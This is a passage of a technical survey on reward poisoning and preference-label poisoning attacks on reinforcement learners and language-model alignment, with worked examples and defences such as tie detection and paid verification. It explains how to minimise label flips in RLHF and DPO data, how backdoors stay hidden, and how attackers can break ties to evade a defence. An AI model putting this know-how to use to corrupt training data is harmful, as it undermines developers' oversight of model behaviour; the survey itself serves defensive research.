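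For normally distributed rewards, shifting a reward by $x$ gives an observer $x^2/(2\sigma^2)$ units of information. In the two-arm example, the attack on the better arm shifts each reward by 0.4, which gives 8 units, and the even split shifts rewards on both arms by 0.2, which gives 2. An observer who knows the true means and accepts one false alarm in a million observations needs about $\log(10^6)$, or 14 units, to detect an attack. That takes about two altered rewards for the attack on the better arm and about seven for the even split. Such an observer therefore detects both almost immediately, including the one that has an attack cost of only 50.

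Measured by average information per round over a million rounds, however, the attack on the better arm is two thousand times stealthier than the even split. It alters only 124 rewards, which reveal an average of about 0.001 units per round, and this average tends to zero as the run goes on. The even split reveals 2 units in every round. But most of the rewards altered by the first attack come early, and the evidence in them is overwhelming. A long-run average suits the case that Russo and Proutiere study, where a fixed policy is under constant attack. For an attack on a learner, an assessor should look at how the evidence accumulates from the start of training, because a long-run average can make a short, blatant attack look almost invisible.

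The information measure also assumes that the observer knows how the system normally behaves. An observer who has to estimate this from data the attacker has already altered faces the problem of the constant shift again.

### Keeping ordinary performance unchanged

Research on backdoors uses another definition of stealth. A backdoor is behaviour that a learner acquires during training and shows only when a certain trigger appears in its input. The attack counts as stealthy if the system does its job as well as before, since the people who trained it will judge it by its performance.

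Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, define the aim as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[ \, | V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s) | \, \big],$$

where $V^M$ is the value of a policy in the ordinary, unpoisoned environment $M$, $\pi^+$ is the policy the learner acquires under attack and $\pi$ the one it would have acquired otherwise. Their attack alters both the rewards and what the learner observes during training. In six simulated tasks, among them driving, stock trading and video games, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen action 100% of the time, and the poisoned learners earned at least 96.5% of the normal return. The lowest figure is for a driving task in which the return varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so a trainer could not have distinguished the loss from chance.

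*Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters only the rewards. The changes should be small, to escape statistical detection during training, and the finished policy should behave normally when the trigger is absent. In tests on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2D, performance fell by 2.18% and 4.59% without the trigger, and by up to 82.31% and 71.27% with it. These percentages measure how well the attack meets the second condition. For the first, the attack keeps the reward changes small, which again treats low cost as a substitute for low detectability.

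A check on ordinary performance does not cover the training data. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their reward changes can become arbitrarily large, and that a victim who scanned the rewards for outliers might find them. An attack can therefore fully satisfy this definition and still be easy to spot in the reward log.

Average reward is also insensitive to what happens in rare situations, even without a deliberate trigger. In the earlier example with two states, the learner spends a tenth of its time in state 1, where the attacker wants it to take an action worth 0.5 instead of 0.8. Even though the attack makes it choose the worse action every time it reaches that state, its average reward falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. This loss of under 4% is about the size of the losses in the backdoor studies. If the learner spent a hundredth of its time there, the loss would be under 0.4%. If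 the attacker must secure a margin in average reward, such an attack has a high attack cost and is conspicuous in the reward log, but is nearly invisible in the performance figures.

The bandit attacks show the opposite pattern. A learner that pulls an arm worth 0.5 instead of one worth 0.8 loses more than a third of its reward, so comparing it with a clean training run would expose the attack, however low the attack cost. Without a clean run, a trainer who has never seen the system do better than 0.5 may conclude that the task is hard.

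## Counting flipped labels in preference data

The attacks described so far change numerical rewards. Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead, because scoring an answer is hard but saying which of two answers is better is fairly easy. An attacker who controls some of the comparison labels can change the reward signal by reversing those labels.

### From comparisons to a trained model

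Each record in a preference data set holds a prompt $x$, two candidate answers $y$ and $z$, and a label that marks the answer an annotator preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that an annotator prefers $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

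If $y$ scores 1 higher than $z$, this probability is 73%. The developer chooses the scores that make the recorded labels most likely. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers without moving too far from a reference policy, usually the model before this training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the labels, without a separate reward model. The best policy for the second stage multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, so the developer can write the score in terms of the policy. In theory the two methods have the same best policy, so a flipped label affects both.

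An annotator working for the attacker can change only the label, not the prompt or the answers, and the label has just two possible values. Every flip is therefore the same size, so attack cost is naturally measured by the number of flips. Counting flips is equivalent to summing the changes here, although the two measures can rank attacks on numerical rewards differently.

### Label sets that produce the same reward model

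Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, ask how few label flips can produce the reward model an attacker wants. Their reward model uses a language model without its final layer to compute $n$ features for each prompt-answer pair, and the score is a weighted sum of these features. For comparison $i$, only the difference $d_i$ between the two answers' features matters.

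Let $\theta_i$ be 1 if label $i$ favours the first answer and 0 if it favours the second. The fitted weights $w$ then satisfy

$$\sum_i d_i\, \theta_i \;=\; \sum_i d_i\, \sigma(w \cdot d_i) .$$

The labels appear only on the left, in a sum weighted by the feature differences. Two label sets with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model, even if they differ on many comparisons.

Suppose an attacker already has a set of poisoned labels $\theta_A$ that works. The cheapest equivalent set is the one closest to the original labels $\theta_O$ with the same weighted sum:

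$$\min_{\zeta} \; \|\zeta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O), \qquad 0 \le \theta_O + \zeta \le 1 .$$

Here $\zeta$ is the change to the labels, and $\Phi$ is a table whose columns are the feature differences. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve. Labels can be fractional, so $\theta_i = 0.7$ means seven of ten annotators preferred the first answer.

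In an example with four comparisons and one feature, the feature differences are 1, 1, 1 and 2. All four labels originally favour the first answer, so the weighted sum is 5. Flipping the first two labels lowers it to 3, and so does flipping only the fourth. Both attacks therefore produce the same reward model, but the second flips one label instead of two. The model's fitted weight is about 0.29, and it predicts that annotators prefer the first answer 57% of the time in the first three comparisons and 64% of the time in the fourth.

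Shared features restricted the attacker in the earlier three-arm bandit. Here, they still determine which reward models are possible, but they also let the attacker get the same result by flipping different labels.

### How low the count can go

Kusaka and colleagues bound the least cost by splitting the label change $\delta = \theta_A - \theta_O$ into a part that affects the fitted weights and a part that has no effect. The first part is $P\delta$, where the matrix $P = \Phi^\dagger\Phi$ projects onto the rows of $\Phi$. When cost is the summed change, the least cost is at least

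$$\frac{\|P\delta\|_2^2}{\|P\delta\|_\infty} .$$

Every equivalent change $\zeta$ has the same effective part, so its inner product with $P\delta$ is always $\|P\delta\|_2^2$. That product cannot exceed the summed absolute change in $\zeta$ times the largest absolute entry of $P\delta$. In the example, $P\delta$ is $-\tfrac{2}{7}(1, 1, 1, 2)$. Its sum of squares and its largest absolute entry are both $4/7$, so the summed absolute change must be at least 1, and no equivalent set of changes can total less than flipping the fourth label.

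The attacker can use $P\delta$ itself as the change, which gives an upper bound on the cost, provided that every label stays between 0 and 1. In the example, the labels do stay in that range, and the cost is $10/7$, or about 1.43. If some labels would leave the range, the theorem's construction mixes $P\delta$ with the original change until they all fit. But when every poisoned label is 0 or 1, there is no room for mixing, so the bound rises to the original number of flips. For a data set with one label per comparison, the proven upper bound is therefore often just the cost of the original attack.

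The saving depends on the number of features relative to the number of comparisons. Each feature adds an equation the new labels must satisfy, and each comparison adds a label the attacker can adjust. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features never lowers the minimum cost of reaching the same target. Suppose the four comparisons also differ in a second feature, by 1, 0, 1 and 0. Flipping only the fourth label no longer matches flipping the first two, because it gives the wrong sum for the second feature. The minimum cost rises from 1 to 1.5 if labels can be fractional, and to 2 if they must be whole.

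In a rough calculation for random features, if the original attack flips $k$ labels chosen at random, the summed size of $P\delta$ is about $0.8\sqrt{nk}$ when comparisons greatly outnumber features. For an attack that flips 10% of the labels, this sum is below $k$ once there are more than about six comparisons per feature.

### Simulations and tests on language models

Simulations by Kusaka and colleagues gave a similar threshold. They generated random features and started from two attacks, one that flipped 10% of the labels at random and one based on RLHFPoison, a published method for making a language model write longer answers. The linear program began to lower the cost when there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features. The reduction grew with the size of the data set, though more slowly for RLHFPoison than for random flips. The lower bound and the summed size of $P\delta$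 differed by a factor of three to four, and the minimised costs lay between them.

The solutions had to be rounded to serve as labels, and the rounding disturbed the reward model. Kusaka and colleagues measured the disturbance as a share of the original attack's effect on predicted preferences. It was around 10% in sufficiently large data sets with one annotator per comparison, and smaller with more annotators.

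The next experiments used three language models with 3,072 to 5,120 features. RLHFPoison flipped 5% of the labels, and the linear program searched for a smaller set of flips with the same effect. The models were then trained with DPO on each version. The table shows how much longer their answers were, on average, than those of a model trained on clean labels.

| Data set and model | Fewer flips | Added length, RLHFPoison | Added length, fewer flips |
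|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The pattern of savings fits the theory. They were larger for HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, than for PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 73,907, and within each data set they shrank as the number of features grew. A third data set had only 3,820 comparisons. With a fifth of them in the test set, fewer comparisons remained than even the smallest model had features, and the linear program produced no saving.

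Equivalent label sets would lengthen the answers by the same amount, but these two did not. On HH-RLHF, flipping 30% fewer labels halved the length added to Phi-3.5-mini's answers, while on PKU-SafeRLHF the added length increased for Llama-2-13b. The drops for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF are within the standard errors, which are as large as 55 percentage points. Kusaka and colleagues do not report how much RLHFPoison lengthens answers when it flips 30% fewer labels, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction in flips comes from choosing better labels and how much from running a weaker attack.

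### Whole flips in direct preference optimisation

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attacks on DPO in which the attacker can only flip labels, not change them fractionally. The policies are log-linear, so each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The attacker starts from target policy weights instead of a set of poisoned labels, and must find flips that make DPO produce those weights.

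Their main observation is that flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the current policy. Before the flip, a comparison pulls the policy weights towards one answer with strength $\beta\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ measures how far the policy already agrees with the original label and $\beta$ is a DPO setting. After the flip, it pulls them towards the other answer with strength $\beta\sigma(u)$. Since $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, the flip always shifts the gradient by $\beta d_i$, with a sign that depends on the original label.

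At the target weights, the clean data pull away from the target by a total amount written $g^\dagger$. The attack succeeds if and only if the shifts from the flipped labels cancel this pull. The linear program has the same kind of condition, a sum weighted by feature differences, but here each label is either flipped or not. DPO here also penalises moving away from the reference policy, so each label set leads to a single policy. In the four-comparison example, the 16 possible label sets lead to only six different policies.

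Allowing only whole flips makes the exact problem much harder. Even with one feature, the attacker has to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Yang and colleagues note that deciding whether any successful set of flips exists is NP-hard.

Bounds are still easy to compute. If each feature vector has length at most 1, a single flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the number of flips must be at least

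$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon}{2\beta} ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error that the attacker will accept. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, a target that requires a total shift of 2 needs at least one flip, which agrees with the other lower bound. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so an attack may need more of them. But it also weakens the pull of the clean data, which makes up most of $g^\dagger$ when the penalty is light, so a low $\beta$ is not much protection by itself.

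They also give conditions that rule out every attack with at most $K$ flips. One is that $\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon$ exceeds $\sqrt{K}$ times the spectral norm of the table of shifts. This norm is large when many comparisons shift the gradient in similar directions. In the example it is $\sqrt{7}$, about 2.65, so no single flip can produce a shift of 3. If the condition fails, an attack may or may not exist.

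Yang and colleagues used two search methods, a slow one that aims for the fewest flips and a fast greedy one for an attacker with a fixed budget. They took comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences data set and computed 768 features for each answer with a small language model. In one test they chose 7 of 50 labels at random, calculated the total shift that flipping them would cause, and gave the methods only that total. Both found the same seven labels. Retraining on the flipped labels moved the policy 0.224 from the clean one. That is about 19 times the distance, in their main runs, between policies trained on the recovered flips and policies trained on the true ones.

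These tests check whether the methods can find a small attack that must exist, because the researchers built the target from one. They do not show how many flips it would take to install a behaviour that an attacker wants. The largest test on real data had 401 comparisons, so there were always more features than comparisons. Almost every label set then leads to a different policy, and usually no smaller set of flips has the same effect. The policy distances are also weak evidence, because they changed little even when the slow method missed most of the true flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets.

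### Adding comparisons instead of flipping labels

An attacker who can add new records has more freedom. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) measures cost as the number of comparisons added to an otherwise unchanged data set. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole environment and can produce a pair of answers with any feature difference it chooses. For a language model, that means finding a response whose features are close to a chosen point.

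The least cost has a simple form for DPO when there is no existing data. The only thing holding the policy back is then the penalty for leaving the reference policy, which has strength $\lambda$. An added comparison that favours the target policy by $u$ contributes a pull of $u/(1+e^u)$. The pull is weak if $u$ is small, since the answers hardly differ in the relevant direction, and weak again if $u$ is large, since the policy already agrees with the label. It peaks at about 0.278. Ignoring the attacker's tolerance, the number of comparisons needed is therefore about

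$$\frac{\lambda \, \|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\|^2}{0.278} ,$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$ are now the weights of the target and reference policies. With $\lambda = 1$ and a distance of 10, the attacker needs about 360 comparisons. Doubling the distance takes about 1,440.

The bounds are much looser when there are existing data. Nika and colleagues' upper bounds grow in proportion to the number of existing comparisons, but their lower bound for DPO subtracts that number. With 10,000 existing comparisons and the same distance of 10, the lower bound is negative. Yang and colleagues cite this work as proof that the number of comparisons the attacker must add scales with the size of the original data set, which is a stronger claim than the bounds support. If the existing data already favour the target, the attacker needs to add few comparisons or none.

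Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack relative to RLHF as the target moves away from the reference policy. This depends on what the penalty applies to, which in RLHF is the reward weights. If both methods use the same features, the reward weights that produce the target policy have a length of $\beta$ times the distance between the two policies. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the same $\lambda$, a distance of 10 would take 4 added comparisons for RLHF and 360 for DPO. But a developer would have no particular reason to use the same $\lambda$ for quantities on such different scales, so the result is a poor guide to which method is safer in practice.

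| | Kusaka and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Nika and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | Flips, fractions allowed | Whole flips | New comparisons |
| Learner in the theory | Linear reward model | Log-linear DPO | Linear reward model, log-linear DPO |
| Starting point | Poisoned labels or a target reward model | Target policy weights | Target policy |
| Main cost result | Linear program with a lower bound | Lower bound and conditions that rule out small attacks | Upper bounds, and a lower bound for DPO |
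| Largest test on real data | 160,800 comparisons | 401 comparisons | None |

### Where the idealisations matter

Fractional labels make the linear program solvable, but they can understate the cost. In the four-comparison example, flipping only the first label lowers the weighted sum by 1. The linear program would achieve the same effect by moving the fourth label halfway, at a cost of 0.5. With two annotators per comparison, this means reversing one of their two labels on the fourth comparison instead of both on the first. With one annotator, half a flip is impossible, so the true least cost is 1.

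In larger data sets, a linear program of this kind always has a best solution with no more fractional labels than features. For HH-RLHF, that limit is 3,072 labels, which is under 2% of the comparisons. But the minimised attack on Phi-3.5-mini flipped only about 5,600 labels, so a large share of them could have been fractional before rounding. This may be one reason the attack lost so much of its effect.

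The assumption of fixed features is less realistic for language models, since training usually adjusts the whole network. Kusaka and colleagues extend the theory to features that change. Different reward models can then fit the same labels equally well, so they ask only whether the attacker's target could be one of them. In the worst case for the defender, the new labels have to match a single weighted sum instead of one for every feature, so the attacker may need to flip very few labels. They consider this case too pessimistic, because training may produce a different reward model and features that reduce the problem to one sum may not exist. In their experiments, they computed the new labels as if the initial features were fixed, and the uneven results in the table suggest that this approximation is rough.

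The DPO analysis has a similar limitation because it relies on linearity. Yang and colleagues show that a flip still causes an exact shift in the gradient of a neural network policy, but the shift depends on the network's current weights. The attacker could make the shifts cancel at the target weights, and training might still end up elsewhere. In RLHF, a flip causes a fixed shift in the gradient if the reward model is linear, but the final policy also depends on the second stage of training, which their theory does not cover.

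Assuming access to the whole data set probably overstates the attacker's power more than any other assumption. Kusaka and colleagues describe the attacker as an annotator, yet the linear program needs the features and labels of every comparison and allows any label to be flipped. A real annotator would see only a small share of the comparisons. In the example, someone who labels only the first two comparisons has to flip both, at a cost of 2, and someone who labels only the third cannot reach the target at all. An assessor can account for limited access by setting $\zeta$ to zero for every comparison outside the attacker's reach, which keeps the program linear and can only raise the cost.

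### Whether fewer flips are harder to notice

The linear program reduces the number of flips by moving them to comparisons with more influence on the reward model. In the example, it replaces two flips at a feature difference of 1 with one at a difference of 2. Whether that makes the attack less noticeable depends on how someone checks the labels.

One check compares the labels with a trusted reward model, perhaps fitted to earlier data, and asks how unlikely they are. If the trusted weight is 1, the genuine label in each of the first two comparisons is 2.7 times as likely as the flipped one, and together the two flips make the data 7.4 times less likely. Flipping the fourth label alone also makes the data 7.4 times less likely. This holds in general. For any reward weights $w$, the logarithm of the labels' probability is

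$$w \cdot \sum_i d_i \theta_i + \text{a term that does not depend on the labels} ,$$

so label sets with the same weighted sum are equally likely under every reward model that uses these features. Minimising the number of flips does not remove any of the evidence that such a test adds up. It concentrates the evidence in fewer labels, and a reviewer who looks at the most surprising labels first would find the single flip more easily.

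Fewer flips are harder to detect by relabelling a random sample. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with a quarter of honest labels and three quarters of flipped ones. If 5% of labels are flipped, the overall disagreement rate rises from 25% to 27.5%, and the reviewer needs a sample of about 1,200 labels for that rise to equal two standard errors. With 30% fewer flips, the reviewer needs about 2,500. But this assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to spot any flip. A large feature difference may go with an obvious difference in quality, and then the more influential flips would stand out. The feature difference may also reflect something like length or style that has little to do with which answer is better.

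The linear program doesn't account for this because it weights every flip equally. An assessor with estimates of how noticeable each flip is could use them as weights in the objective, and the program would stay linear. If flipping the fourth label were three times as noticeable as flipping either of the first two, the attacker would do better with the original two-flip attack.

Attacks that add data are a more extreme case. Those that Nika and colleagues construct repeat the single most effective comparison, which keeps the number of added comparisons low. A routine search for duplicates would immediately find 360 copies of the same record. The attacker could vary the wording, but the copies would still cluster around one feature difference.

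None of the three papers measures whether anyone would notice the attack. Kusaka and colleagues report the number of flips and the length of the answers, Yang and colleagues report how many flips their methods recover and how far the policy moves, and Nika and colleagues prove bounds on the number of added comparisons. Kusaka and colleagues could have tested this with their existing label sets by asking new annotators to judge the comparisons flipped in each version of the attack and a sample of untouched ones, then comparing how often the annotators disagreed with the recorded labels in each group.

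## Using the cost calculation for defence

An assessor uses the minimum attack cost in defence by comparing it with what a particular person could change. An intruder with access to stored rewards might be able to alter every entry, but only within the range the system accepts. A dishonest annotator can reverse only their own labels. The assessor therefore lists who can alter which rewards, and by how much, and adds those limits to the optimisation problem before solving it.

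### From a minimum cost to a list of things to protect

In the example with a rarely visited state, the least $\ell_\infty$ cost was 0.65 for a margin of 0.1 and about 0.15 for a margin close to zero. If the system rejects any stored reward that differs from a trusted estimate by more than 0.3, the learner looks safe at a cost of 0.65 but not at 0.15. The lower figure is the right one to use because an exact planner needs almost no margin.

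The same comparison applies to preference labels. The minimised attack by Kusaka and colleagues on HH-RLHF flipped about 5,600 of 160,800 labels for the smallest model. An annotator who provides 1% of the labels controls about 1,600, too few to carry out this attack alone. Four such annotators would have to flip almost nine in ten of their labels.

The assessor then looks for the states or comparisons that keep the minimum attack cost low. A direct method is to fix one state's rewards at their true values, as if the defender had secured them, and solve the problem again. Rakhsha and colleagues needed 0.61 seconds per solution with 100 states, so trying every state in turn would take about a minute. The defender should first secure the states that raise the minimum cost most when their rewards are fixed.

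In the rare-state example, securing state 1 makes the attack impossible. Actions do not affect transitions there, so nothing the attacker does in state 2 can change which action is better in state 1. The defender has to secure only the tenth of the learner's steps that occur in state 1, and securing the other nine tenths would not hinder the attack.

When actions lead to different states, securing the rewards in one state may raise the cost of an attack without preventing it. In the stay-or-move example by Ma and colleagues, securing both rewards in state A raises the minimum $\ell_2$ cost from 2 to about 4.2. The attacker can still succeed by raising the reward for moving from B to A to about 4.2, which makes it worth going to B to collect that reward. If rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can't raise it that far, and the attack fails at any margin.

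For preference data, the assessor secures labels instead of states, perhaps by paying for a second opinion. In the example with four comparisons, securing the fourth label raises the minimum number of flips from one to two, while securing any other label leaves it at one.

### Misreading a cost

The figure of 5,600 flips is an upper bound on what the attacker needs to lengthen the answers this much, not a minimum. The linear program searched only for label sets that reproduce the reward model of one existing attack, and a different reward model might lengthen the answers just as much with fewer flips. Attack costs found by heuristic search, including all those for deep learners, are also upper bounds.

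A defender needs a lower bound, such as the threshold that Zhang and colleagues prove for Q-learning, even though it can be very conservative. In the stay-or-move example, the threshold is a tenth of what a fixed attack needs.

Another mistake is to report the cost in a norm unrelated to what anyone monitors. In the rare-state example, an operator who watches only the average recorded reward would see a small improvement, even though the largest change is 0.65. The attack raises the target action's reward in state 1 to 1.15, so a learner that follows the target policy records an average of $0.1 \times 1.15 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.835$, up from 0.80 before the attack.

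A failed attack shows only that one method failed with one budget, though some assessors treat it as proof of safety. The threshold above covers every attack whose changes all stay below it, and the linear-MDP test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues covers every attack with a sublinear total cost. Both rely on assumptions that a real system may not meet, but an assessor can check whether it does.

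### Recognising a least-cost attack by its ties

A learner can also exploit the attacker's effort to minimise cost. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers a planner that receives poisoned rewards and knows the transition probabilities, but has never seen the original rewards. The attacker solves the convex program that minimises the $\ell_2$ cost. Lowering a neighbouring policy's score further than necessary would raise that cost, so every neighbour the attacker had to lower ends up with the same score, exactly $\epsilon_\dagger$ below the target policy's.

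A bandit with four arms makes the pattern visible. The attacker wants the learner to prefer arm D by a margin of 0.1.

| Arm | Original mean | After the least-cost attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.775 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.775 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| D (target) | 0.5 | 0.875 |

After the poisoning, three arms that had different means have exactly the same mean, which would be an odd coincidence in unpoisoned data. The homogeneity test examines one arm at a time, so it would miss this if the shift was constant from the start. The learner can identify the target, which is now the best arm, and the margin, which is the gap between the target and the next-best arm, but it cannot tell how far each arm's mean has moved.

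Banihashem and colleagues describe exactly which original rewards remain possible. Let $\Theta$ be the set of tied pairs of state and action, and let $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. A reward table $R$ could have been the original if and only if

$$R = \widehat{R} + \sum_{(s,a)\in\Theta} \alpha_{s,a} \big( \psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger} \big) \quad \text{for some } \alpha_{s,a} \ge 0 .$$

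In a bandit, this means raising each tied arm by any amount and lowering the target arm by the sum of those amounts. The true amounts in the example are 0.225, 0.125 and 0.025, which add up to the 0.375 that the attacker added to D.

The learner then chooses the policy whose score is best under the worst of these possible originals. Since the amounts have no upper limit, a bandit learner that pulls D more often than some tied arm could do arbitrarily badly. Excluding such policies leaves a linear program:

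$$\max_{\psi} \; \langle \psi, \widehat{R} \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big\langle \psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger}, \, \psi \big\rangle \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } (s,a)\in\Theta ,$$

where $\psi$ ranges over the time shares that some policy can produce. The defence policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\psi(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\psi(s,a')$. In the example, the learner has to pull each tied arm at least as often as D, and its best choice is to pull all four equally often. It earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 if it trusted the poisoned rewards and 1.0 if nobody had attacked.

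Banihashem and colleagues guarantee that the defence policy's true score is at least as high as its score on the poisoned rewards. The learner can compute its score on the poisoned rewards and use it as a lower bound on the true score. Both scores are 0.8 in this example.

They also compare the loss with and without the defence. Let $\Delta_\dagger$ be the true loss from following the target policy, and $\widehat\Delta$ the amount by which the defence policy trails the target policy on the poisoned rewards. If actions do not affect transitions, the loss with the defence is at most

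$$\max\Big\{ \widehat\Delta, \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_\dagger + \epsilon_\dagger\big) + \widehat\Delta - \epsilon_\dagger \Big\} .$$

In the two-arm example, the attack moves the means from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.7. The defended learner pulls both arms equally often and loses 0.15 instead of 0.3, which equals the formula's bound. As actions gain more influence over which states the learner visits, the factor of one half rises towards one. With enough influence, the bound fails, and the defence can do arbitrarily worse than the target policy under some possible original rewards.

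In the four-state chain, where actions determine the next state, the best policy scored 0.34 on the true rewards with a margin of 0.1, the target policy scored −0.42 and the defence policy scored 0.03. The defence therefore recovered more than half of the loss. The caption assigns −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but that would mean the defence made things worse, and the surrounding text reports an improvement.

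### When the margin is unknown or the attack is not minimal

A learner that does not know the attacker's margin has to pick an upper limit for it. If the limit is high enough, the learner can infer the margin from the smallest gap between the target policy and its neighbours, and the defence works as before. If the limit is too low, the learner concludes that nobody has tampered with the rewards and follows the target policy.

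A high limit can reduce the learner's earnings even without an attack, because unpoisoned rewards also have a smallest gap. In the unpoisoned two-arm example, this gap is 0.3. A learner with a limit of 0.3 or more would suspect an attack, pull both arms equally often and earn 0.65 instead of 0.8. With a limit of 0.2, the learner loses nothing on clean data, but an attacker can evade the defence by using a margin of 0.25. The defence then raises the least $\ell_2$ cost of the attack from 0.283 to 0.389 but doesn't prevent it.

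An attacker can also break the ties. In the four-arm example, it could lower A to 0.75, B to 0.765 and C to 0.775, which raises the $\ell_2$ cost by only about 3%. Only C is then exactly 0.1 behind the target, so the learner divides its pulls between C and D and calculates that it will earn at least 0.825. It actually earns 0.65. The guarantee fails because it assumes a minimum-cost attack.

The attack with the lowest cost is easier to recognise than one that costs slightly more, because it leaves each unwanted action exactly the margin behind the target action. This pattern does not depend on the $\ell_2$ norm, since a non-target-only attack also produces it by lowering the rewards of unwanted actions. An attacker who minimises cost to stay hidden may therefore reveal the target policy and the margin.

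A learner can respond by accepting approximate ties. With a tolerance of 0.03, it would treat all three arms as tied and earn 0.8 again. Banihashem and colleagues ran a similar test with random noise in two larger simulated environments. Noise added after the attack, which disturbs the ties, did more harm than noise that entered before it. Their defence still did better than no defence in both cases. Raising the tolerance from 0.0001 to 0.1 helped with noisy rewards but could lower the score without noise, because the learner then treated some untied actions as tied.

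The theory covers only environments small enough to write as a table, and it does not model an attacker who chooses the margin with this defence in mind.

### Paying for trusted rewards

A learner that can obtain some rewards from a trusted source need not guess how the attacker behaves. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* lets a bandit learner pay for the true reward in any round it chooses, through a secure channel or an audit. The attacker may change any unverified reward to any value from 0 to 1.

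The simplest method, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward while it explores. Once it has identified the best arm with an error probability of $1/T$, it pulls that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards. The attacker then has nothing useful to poison. The expected number of verifications is at most of order

$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2} ,$$

where $i^*$ is the best arm and $\Delta_i$ is the amount by which arm $i$ trails it. In the two-arm example over a million rounds, this is about 150, ignoring constants. If the arms differed by only 0.01, it would be about 138,000.

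The regret stays of order $\log T$, as it would for a good learner without an attack, so the defence's cost when there is no attack comes mostly from the verifications, which the defender must make either way. Because the learner ignores later rewards, it would also never notice if readers lost interest in its chosen article, a drawback the theory leaves out. A second method, Secure-UCB, mixes exploration with use of the best arm and achieves the same orders of regret and verifications. No method can keep regret of order $\log T$ against every attack with fewer than order $\log T$ verifications. The least attack cost against UCB with bounded rewards is also of order $\log T$, so the defender's cost grows no faster than the attacker's.

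A fixed verification budget gives weaker protection. If the learner can verify only $B$ rewards from $K$ arms and the attacker has no limit, there is some bandit on which the regret is of order $T\sqrt{K/B}$. For two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, that is about 14,000 before constants. In this worst case the arms' mean rewards are very close together, so a learner could do much better when the gap is 0.3.

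Another method, Secure-BARBAR, defends against an attacker who can change rewards by at most $C$ in total and must choose each change before seeing which arm the learner pulls. It verifies the first $B/K$ rewards from each arm, then keeps each arm's estimate close to its verified average. With 5,000 verified rewards per arm and 95% confidence, the statistical part of the allowed gap is about 0.02. The attack adds regret of order $C$ or $T/\sqrt{B}$, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. With the same million rounds and 10,000 verifications, verification starts to help once the attacker can change rewards by more than about 10,000 in total. The paper leaves open how well limited verification works against an attacker who sees the learner's choices and whose budget is unknown.

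### Learning to defend during training

Tie detection and capped verification both have settings that a defender may choose badly. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models defence as a game of $T$ rounds against an adaptive attacker. One of its two algorithms, Exp3-DARP, learns its setting during the game using Exp3, a bandit method that makes no assumption about how rewards arise. Its regret relative to a defence that used the best setting throughout is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, that is about 0.001 per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound does not cover the loss relative to an undefended learner on clean rewards.

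*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* trains the defence in advance. The learner is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its weights stay fixed once it is in use, and it adapts to a new task by reading a record of its past actions and rewards. An attacker who poisons the rewards in that record can mislead it without affecting its training.

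The method, AT-DPT, starts with a transformer trained to predict the best action across many tasks, then trains it further on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower the transformer's true reward while the transformer learns to predict the best action from poisoned records. The bandit tests used five arms with means between 0 and 1 and runs of 500 steps, and the attacker altered 40% of rewards. The table gives total regret, so lower is better.

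| Learner | Attack aimed at this learner | Random shifts | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
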